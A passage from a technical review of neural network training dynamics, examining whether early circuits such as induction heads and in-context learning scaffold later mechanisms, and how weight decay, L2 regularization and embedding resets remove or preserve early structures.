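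A successful rescue shows that the part is enough for learning to start. It doesn't show that the part comes from X in ordinary training, since another structure might supply it.

Dahiya and Blondin did a simpler transplant in Pythia, with no further training. Given the mature suppressing head, the early models chose the right name 69%, 89% and 81% of the time at the three sizes. The early models could therefore use the head, but this doesn't show whether copying helps the head develop.

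### Removing the structure after training

A claim that something is a scaffold needs two comparisons. Let *M* be a measure of the later mechanism, such as accuracy on a task that depends on it:

formation effect = *M*(control run) − *M*(suppressed run)

operation effect = *M*(finished network) − *M*(finished network with the structure removed)

Suppression measures only the formation effect, which is large for both scaffolds and lasting foundations, so it can't distinguish between them. They differ in the operation effect, which is close to zero for a scaffold and large for a lasting foundation.

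Removing a structure can seem harmless because other parts do the same job. In the two-layer network with eight heads in layer 2, Singh and colleagues found that switching off any single head except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy, and switching off the strongest lowered it by about one percentage point. But the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and so could the other seven together. Ablating one head at a time would have suggested that none mattered. To avoid this mistake, researchers can remove all the similar parts together and test what each can do alone.

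Ablation can also make a structure seem necessary when it isn't, because the resulting failure can reflect brittleness rather than real reliance on the structure, as Chen and colleagues point out. Starting suppression late in training is gentler than ablation because the network can adapt as the structure disappears. If performance holds up, the network can do without the structure, even if it would have failed after a sudden ablation.

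The result also depends on when researchers remove the structure. Dahiya and Blondin gave Pythia models prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 23. They replaced the internal vector at "23" with one from a prompt with a different year. At step 1,000 this improved the task score by 0.08 to 0.32, depending on the model's size, but at the end of training it lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74. To measure the operation effect, researchers have to ablate the structure after the later mechanism has formed.

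### A worked example: the spiking network

Keskin tested both parts of the claim that the extra neurons in a spiking network are an "acquisition scaffold", meaning that they help the network learn but are not needed afterwards. Removing them after training left 16 of 20 networks with full performance. Removing neurons that had never helped with learning would give the same result, so the claim depends on whether the extra neurons helped the networks learn.

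In the main comparison, 15 of 50 networks without the extra neurons failed, a rate of 30%. In a separate experiment on timing, Keskin set the neurons' weights to zero at various points in training. Thirteen networks had them at zero from the start, and all 13 learned the task. If each had a 30% chance of failing, the probability of this would be

0.7^13 ≈ 0.0097, or about 1%

Keskin describes the result as consistent with a 30% failure rate, but 0 failures in 13 would have a probability of 1% at that rate, which is evidence against it. This calculation treats 30% as exact, although it is an estimate from 50 networks. Fisher's exact test, which compares 0 failures in 13 with 15 in 50, gives a probability of about 2%, which is still low.

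Keskin also retrained the first 25 of the 50 starting points without the extra neurons, and two failed. According to the paper, the same two had failed before and the other 23 succeeded both times. If so, 13 of the original 15 failures came from the last 25 starting points, which makes the 30% figure look stranger.

| Networks trained without the extra neurons | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
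| Main comparison, first 25 starting points | 2 of 25 | 8% |
| Main comparison, last 25 starting points | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Timing experiment, neurons absent from the start | 0 of 13 | 0% |

If the failures had fallen at random among the 50 starting points, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 times, so some unreported difference between the two halves may have caused many of them. If the true failure rate were 8%, 13 successes in a row would happen about a third of the time, and the timing experiment's result would be unsurprising. But the extra neurons would then have few failures to prevent. The difference between two failures in 25 without them and at most one in 25 with them is not meaningful.

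The timing experiment doesn't show the pattern expected of a scaffold either. Removing a scaffold at the start should do the most harm, but the only failures came when Keskin removed the neurons at epoch 5, 10 or 25. One network reached 99.5% accuracy when the neurons were removed at the start, but only 53.0% when they were removed at epoch 5. Keskin suggests that networks come to depend on the neurons during training. That would mean the networks needed the neurons because they had trained with them, though four failures in 37 runs are too few to be sure.

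Keskin also argues that the extra neurons do more than speed up learning, because two failed networks stayed at chance for all 50 epochs. But a network on a long plateau before a sudden improvement could look the same over those epochs. The experiment also lacked a matched control with plain connections from input to output, which might have worked just as well as the extra neurons. Keskin calls this the most important comparison still to run.

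There is fairly good evidence that trained networks can mostly do without the neurons, but only weak evidence that networks need them to learn, so the claim that they act as a scaffold is also weak.

### Where checkpoints and suppression disagree

In three of the main cases, the order of events suggested that an early structure helped a later one, but experiments that blocked the early structure did not support this. ICL came before context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) and shared a layer with it, but CIWL formed as usual without ICL. Although many FV heads began as induction heads, FV heads also formed in a model that could hardly copy. Networks counted single tokens before pairs, but they learned to count pairs sooner when counting single tokens was useless.

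The order in which two structures appear can't establish that the first supports the second, because an easily learned competitor also appears before the mechanism it delays. Observation can also miss a dependence that suppression reveals. For example, a comparison of finished BERT models did not show that grammatical ability depends on syntax heads.

For some structures, only checkpoints are available. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads in OLMoE, with a selectivity score of 50× as the threshold for membership in the circuit. The two heads that scored highest when the circuit formed fell from above 150× to 3× or less, and the early circuit overlapped the final one by only about a third. Without a run that blocks the early heads, we can't tell how they affected the later ones.

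### The main cases compared

In this table, "passed" means the result is what a scaffold would produce, "failed" means the result is evidence against a scaffold, and a dash means there is no such test.

| Early structure → later mechanism | Suppression | Strength varied | Timing varied | Part supplied | Removed afterwards | Matched control | Most likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective neurons → accurate image classification | passed | passed | passed | – | passed | – | closest to a scaffold |
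| Extra spiking neurons → learning the task | mixed | – | failed | – | mostly passed | – | unclear |
| Syntax heads → grammar | passed | passed | mixed | – | probably failed | – | lasting foundation |
| Induction heads → FV heads | failed | mixed | – | – | passed | partial | bystander or weak competitor |
| ICL → CIWL | failed | – | – | – | passed (ICL fades by itself) | – | bystander or weak competitor |
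| Layer 2 built for CIWL → ICL | passed | – | mixed | passed | failed | – | lasting foundation |
| Counting single tokens → counting pairs | failed | failed | – | – | – | – | competitor |
| Copying names → suppressing the repeated name | – | – | – | partial (no further training) | – | – | unknown |
| First subject-verb agreement head → its successor | – | – | – | – | – | – | unknown |
| Early induction heads in OLMoE → later ones | – | – | – | – | – | – | unknown |

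## Which regularization keeps or removes early structures

An early structure can remain after it stops being useful, because a weight that no longer affects the loss has zero gradient and gradient descent doesn't change it. Whether the structure lasts to the end of training then depends largely on the regularizer, which is usually some form of weight decay. Weight decay can remove an unused structure, but it can also preserve an early one if the replacement needs larger weights.

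### How weight decay shrinks an unused circuit

Weight decay adds a second effect to each training step:

*w* ← (1 − ηλ) · *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If a circuit no longer affects the loss, the last term is zero, and each of its weights shrinks by the same factor at every step. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 1, which makes the factor 0.999. A weight that starts at 1 then shrinks like this:

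| Steps without a gradient | One weight | Product of two such weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| 693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| 4,600 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The last column matters because most circuits span more than one layer. Their effect on the output depends on a product of weights, so it fades faster than any single weight does.

A circuit that is still slightly useful shrinks only part of the way. Suppose that the loss near a weight's best value *w*\* is (*h*/2)(*w* − *w*\*)², where the curvature *h* measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves away. The gradient and the decay then balance at

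*w* = *w*\* · *h* / (*h* + λ)

The weight keeps 91% of its best value if *h* is ten times λ, but only 9% if *h* is a tenth of λ. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) proposes a similar threshold for whole circuits, in which weight decay destroys a circuit once the curvature falls below the decay strength. The paper offers this theoretical condition as an explanation of how memorizing circuits disappear.

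The constant factor does not apply to every optimizer. Adam, a common one, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If researchers add L2 regularization to the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too. An unused weight then shrinks at first by about η per step, however small λ is. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.1 would lose most of its size within a few hundred steps. AdamW, which applies the decay separately, would shrink it by less than 1% in that time.

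*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, in a language model with 30 million weights, Adam with L2 regularization left 24% of the feed-forward units nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW. Balancing the decay across units reduced the 24% to 1.3% and also lowered the loss on held-out text. The paper concludes that the size of a circuit in a trained network partly reflects the learning rule. If so, a circuit that shrinks during training, like the one for subject-verb agreement in Pythia, may shrink partly because of the optimizer and not only because the task needs fewer parts.

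### When decay preserves the early structure

Suppose that an early circuit and a later one can each do the whole task, and that the network minimizes *L* + λ*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared weights. The early circuit gives the lower total if

λ · (*S*_late − *S*_early) > *L*_early − *L*_late

The left side is the extra weight penalty of the later circuit, and the right side is how much better it fits the data. Suppose the early circuit has a loss of 0.02 and squared weights of 100, while the later one has a loss of 0.01 and squared weights of 300. Without regularization, the later circuit has the lower loss. Once λ exceeds 0.01/200, or 0.00005, the early circuit has the lower total loss, including the penalty. If the later circuit fits better and also needs less weight, its total is lower with any amount of decay.

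An early structure tends to stay if the loss still depends on it, or if replacing it would increase the weight penalty more than it would reduce the loss. It tends to disappear once another circuit performs the same function with a smaller weight penalty. This comparison has limits, because training may never move the network from one solution to the other, and a very large λ can make the penalty on both solutions outweigh the reduction in loss they provide.

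*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) applies this idea to memorization. It argues that weight decay strengthens circuits that generalize once the dataset is large, because they tend to need smaller weights than circuits that memorize. The paper suggests that the same difference could explain why in-context learning (ICL) lasts longer under weight decay. The later strategy in that case is memorization, so weight decay protects the early structure instead of removing it as in the other experiment.

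### The clean-up phase of grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples until much later. Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it with AdamW on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

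The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For an answer *c*, it computes a sum of terms of the form cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), each of which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. It uses five values of ω, called key frequencies. With these frequencies identified, the researchers could measure the two solutions separately. They measured the trigonometric solution by keeping only the key frequencies in the network's outputs, and memorization by removing those frequencies and checking how well the network still did on the training data.

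- **Memorization (epochs 0–1,400).** The training loss fell, and the key frequencies contributed nothing.
- **Circuit formation (1,400–9,400).** The network came to rely on the key frequencies for the training data, although its loss on new pairs hardly changed.
- **Clean-up (9,400–14,000).** The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and so did the loss on new pairs.

The sudden improvement on new pairs therefore came after the trigonometric circuit had formed, while the network was losing its memorized solution. This clean-up took about as long as weight decay alone would need to shrink unused weights to near zero. Each epoch was one training step, and multiplying an unused weight by 0.999 at each of 4,600 steps reduces it to 1% of its original size.

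After clean-up, the network no longer needed memorization. At the end of training, removing everything except the key frequencies from its outputs lowered the loss by 70%. It is less clear whether memorization had helped the trigonometric circuit form. With enough training data, the losses on training pairs and new pairs fell together, so a separate memorization stage is probably unnecessary. But that result comes from a larger training set, and Nanda and colleagues did not block memorization on the original one.

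Weight decay also seems to have helped build the later circuit. The sum of the squared weights was already falling while the circuit formed. The networks never generalized without weight decay or another regularizer, and they took much longer to generalize with weaker decay. Training without decay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the early structure, because the later circuit may also fail to form.

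Similar stages appear in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found them in networks that learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups, where the squared weights peaked at the end of memorization. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) analyses two-layer networks that start with large weights. These networks first fit the data, then weight decay shrinks their weights, and finally many neurons line up along a few shared directions. This analysis extends the explanation beyond arithmetic, but only to another simple kind of network.

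### A leftover rule for brackets

If weight decay clears out old solutions, networks trained without it should sometimes keep traces of them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like such a trace. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. The models had one, two or three layers and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, with 15 runs for each combination of settings.

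Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, as in "(())". For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, Li and colleagues used sequences such as "))((", which have equal counts but don't nest properly. They scored answers by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts brackets gets 0%.

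Some models scored about 55% because they followed a third rule, which accepts any sequence that starts with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the test sequences start with a closing bracket. This rule would give only about 75% accuracy on the training data, where all the models reached at least 99%. These models must therefore have learned a better rule as well, and used this one only on unfamiliar sequences.

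| Final rule in one-layer models | No weight decay (30 models) | Weight decay (60 models) |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol | 18 | 0 |
| Equal counts | 12 | 60 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a vestigial circuit implements the first-symbol rule. Most one-layer models seemed to follow this rule at some point in training, but none trained with weight decay still followed it at the end. Twelve models dropped the rule without weight decay, so decay is not the only thing that can remove it. The researchers confirmed the rule on individual sequences at five saved checkpoints and inferred it elsewhere from accuracies near 55%. They didn't locate the circuit, and because they didn't block the rule during training, its effect on the counting rule is unknown.

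Simple shrinkage of unused weights may not explain the result. The learning rate was 0.0001, so if the decay was applied separately from the gradient, as in AdamW, a λ of 0.001 would shrink an unused weight by one part in ten million per step. Even after a million steps, one for each training example, the weight would lose only about 10% of its size. Either the optimizer applied the decay more strongly, as Adam does with L2 regularization, or a slight pressure was enough to change which of the two rules the network used.

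Weight decay also did not reliably remove parts that work against a rule. In the deeper models, some heads attended to brackets according to whether the brackets broke the nesting rule. Models with these heads were more likely to follow that rule. But for one common type, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, replacing the learned attention with uniform attention made the models follow the rule more closely. Weight decay made these heads more common. The researchers suggest that the heads are side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar sequences. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so the loss was a poor guide to how the heads would affect unfamiliar ones.

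Weight decay made the counting rule more common in one-layer and three-layer models, but the nesting rule more common in two-layer models. Which rule a model can implement with smaller weights probably depends on its architecture.

### L2 regularization and in-context learning

In the character-labelling task, L2 regularization can preserve the early strategy, in-context learning (ICL). Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with Adam on 1,600 characters and added the sum of its squared weights, scaled by λ, to the loss. As they increased λ, ICL declined more slowly, until it no longer declined within the training time they tested and in-weights learning (IWL) became the transient strategy instead.

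When regularization preserved ICL, the network fit the data less well, and the total loss, including the penalty, levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall. With λ above 0.0001, regularization no longer kept ICL from fading, and IWL never rose above zero, so the network seems to have been too restricted to learn either strategy well.

Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs smaller weights than in-weights learning. This fits the results, but they inferred it from the effect of the penalty, so it isn't independent evidence for the explanation. Measuring how large the weights must be for each strategy to reach the same loss would be a better test.

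A more specific experiment applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. Penalizing only the attention layers did not stop in-context learning (ICL) from fading, but penalizing the feed-forward layers or the image encoder reduced the fading. Earlier research had found that feed-forward layers store memorized facts, so penalizing them probably makes memorization harder without affecting ICL.

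This helps resolve the apparent conflict with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which a penalty on the attention head makes ICL fade. Both results make sense if a penalty's effect depends on which strategy it penalizes more. Making the matching drawings identical instead removes the later strategy's advantage in loss.

Each regularization setting had only two runs. The task was also artificial, and the model was far smaller than most language models.

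### Resetting the embeddings

Another way to preserve an early strategy is to keep erasing the information that its replacement would use. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dual Process Learning* to preserve a strict form of ICL that they call structural ICL. It lets a model use the context even when a token's embedding (the vector the model stores for that token) is random. People do something similar when they work out that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

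Anand and colleagues found that structural ICL appeared early and then vanished in three published BERT models. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal activity, then tested it on sentences in which the noun and the adjective had random embeddings. Accuracy rose early in training but fell back to chance by the end. The models' use of context for ordinary words also faded, but more slowly, especially for rare words. Structural ICL faded in Pythia-1.4B as well.

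To find out how to keep it, they built a small task with a vocabulary of 10,000 made-up nouns and adjectives. For example, after "dog is happy", the correct response to the query "dog" is "happy dog dog", and the correct response to "happy" is "happy happy happy". The network can work out which word is the noun from its position, or memorize each word's type. One in ten words can be either, so memorization alone cannot be fully accurate. With ordinary training, accuracy on familiar words soon became almost perfect, but accuracy on words with random embeddings peaked early and then fell to zero.

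Resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps kept the early strategy, inferring a word's type from context, from fading. Accuracy on random embeddings became nearly perfect, whether the words were equally common or some were much rarer than others. After each reset, the networks had lost what they had stored about individual words and could infer a word's type only from context. The loss therefore still depended on the early strategy, and the gradient maintained it. However, the networks also lost their tendency to favor memorized information, which a language model needs when the context isn't enough.

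Anand and colleagues then reset the embeddings only during the first part of training. Networks trained this way memorized the common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones. Longer resetting periods made the networks rely more on context, while very short ones only sometimes preserved structural ICL.

L2 regularization did not have this effect. When some words were much more common than others, regularized networks still did badly on rare words and random embeddings. This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, who tested ICL on familiar characters with new labels. A penalty on large weights can discourage memorization, but it doesn't expose the network to untrained embeddings. Whether a regularizer preserves ICL therefore depends on the form of ICL being tested.

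The idea also worked when they fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a full-sized language model, for 2,000 steps. At each step, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the originals after the update. The model became much better at simple logical arguments about a term with a random embedding, while ordinary fine-tuning left it poor at them. This shows that the method can add the ability to a pretrained model, but it doesn't show that using the method during pretraining would have kept the ability.

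### When the decay is applied

The timing of weight decay can matter as well as its strength. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested this on a task with eight symbols, each of which stands for a fixed random reordering of 16 keys. Given a key and two symbols, the network must apply one reordering and then the other. The network trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test used the other 19. A network can do well on this test if it learns to combine the reorderings, but not if it only memorizes the training pairs.

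Each run lasted 20,000 steps. Ali applied weight decay either throughout, with λ = 0.001, or during a single period of 5,000 steps, with λ = 0.004, so the total was the same in both cases. The table shows OOD accuracy averaged over three runs.

| When decay was on | Two-layer network | Four-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.151 | 0.11 |
| First quarter | 0.151 | 0.10 |
| Periods in the middle | 0.85–0.93 | 0.46–0.54 |
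| Last quarter | 0.735 | 0.43 |
| Throughout | 0.912 | 0.15 |

In the two-layer network, weight decay in only the first quarter of training was no better than none, while decay periods starting between steps 2,500 and 12,500 worked about as well as decay throughout. Ali attributes this to the network memorizing pairs quickly and learning the general rule slowly. On this account, very early decay shrinks both solutions alike. Once the network has memorized the pairs, decay shrinks the memorized solution and brings back some of the loss, which the general rule can then reduce. The theory also predicts that decay stops helping if it starts too late. Accuracy with decay in only the last quarter was 0.735, which doesn't fit this prediction well.

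The effective period starts surprisingly sharply. Starting the decay at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy from 0.151 to 0.607, and starting it at step 400 raised it to 0.928. But decay from step 0 to 5,000 and decay from step 100 to 5,100 share 4,900 steps, so these results don't show that decay has no effect throughout the first quarter. The difference between those two runs of decay must come from the first 100 steps, the 100 steps after step 5,000, or variation between training runs, which was large for the start at step 100.

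The decay also seems too weak to fit the explanation. With a learning rate of 0.003 and Ali's update rule, a λ of 0.004 shrinks an unused weight by about 0.1% in 100 steps and 6% over the whole period. The theory assumes the decay removes more than half of the memorized solution. Perhaps a small amount of decay is enough when the two solutions are closely balanced, but the theory doesn't show this. Recording the size of the memorized solution before and after the decay would help settle the question.

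The results in deeper networks may reflect the strength of the decay as well as its timing, because decay applied for short periods was four times as strong as decay applied throughout training. Results differed on other tasks. On modular addition, networks generalized at around step 700 with continuous decay, but only at around step 3,500 when decay was limited to the middle of training. On SCAN, a benchmark that tests new combinations of familiar commands, the networks produced no fully correct sequences under any schedule.

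### Evidence from language models

Direct evidence that regularization removes or preserves a particular early solution comes mostly from toy tasks, where researchers know the possible solutions in advance. In larger models, researchers have mainly measured broader quantities, such as the loss or the size of the activations.

Weight decay alone can make a quantity rise and then fall during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies the few extremely large values that appear in a transformer's internal vectors. When training continued from a checkpoint where activations were near their largest, the typical activation kept growing without decay. With decay and a constant learning rate, it shrank by 11% over the period compared. The result for the individual massive activation was less clear, because it levelled off instead of shrinking when the learning rate stayed constant.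 But when there was no decay from the start, it did not peak during the period observed. A rise and fall alone therefore does not show that a competing mechanism has taken over.

Weight decay can also affect a model long after it is switched off. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 162 million to 3.4 billion weights using Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of its updates roughly constant. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, they applied decay for the first 44% of training. When they switched it off, the model's loss was 0.26 nats higher than that of a model trained without decay. The losses were equal after 73% of training, and by the end the model trained with temporary decay had a loss 0.0275 nats lower.

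Early decay helped here, unlike in Ali's experiment. Decay during the first 10% of training lowered the final loss by 0.015 to 0.025 nats at the three model sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. Decay for an equally long period starting 60% of the way through training raised the loss. Most settings had only one run. With AdamW, early decay helped the smallest model but not the one with 405 million weights.

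The decay was far stronger than Ali's. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, it shrank each weight by 0.15% per step for 12,320 steps, which would leave less than a ten-millionth of a weight that training didn't otherwise change. But training kept adding to the weights, so the weight matrices as a whole fell to 12–16% of their size in the model without decay. By the end of training, long after the decay had stopped, they had recovered to only 60–66%.

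Smaller weights make later learning faster in relative terms, since an update of the same size changes a small weight by a larger proportion. To test whether this explains the improvement from early decay, Arefin and colleagues recorded the relative step sizes in 162-million-weight models trained with and without it. They then imposed each set of step sizes on new models whose weight sizes they held fixed. The final loss was about 0.022 nats lower with the steps from the early-decay run than with those from the other run. The difference between the original runs was 0.017 nats. Most of the benefit came from the steps after the decay had ended. But larger relative steps don't always help, and the researchers can't explain why early and late decay have opposite effects.

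This delayed effect complicates experiments that briefly suppress a structure. Any penalty that leaves the weights smaller could change later learning in the same way, even if the structure it targeted had no role. Researchers can check for this by restoring the weights to their normal size when the penalty ends. Arefin and colleagues found that this removed most of the benefit of early decay in two of the smaller models.

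These experiments did not track circuits, so they cannot show whether early decay removed any structures or only changed how quickly the models learned. Repeating the comparison with the checkpoint measurements used on Pythia would help distinguish these possibilities. If the first subject-verb agreement head faded only in the run with decay, and its successor formed in both runs, decay would explain why the early head disappears. That result would not show whether the early head had helped its successor form.
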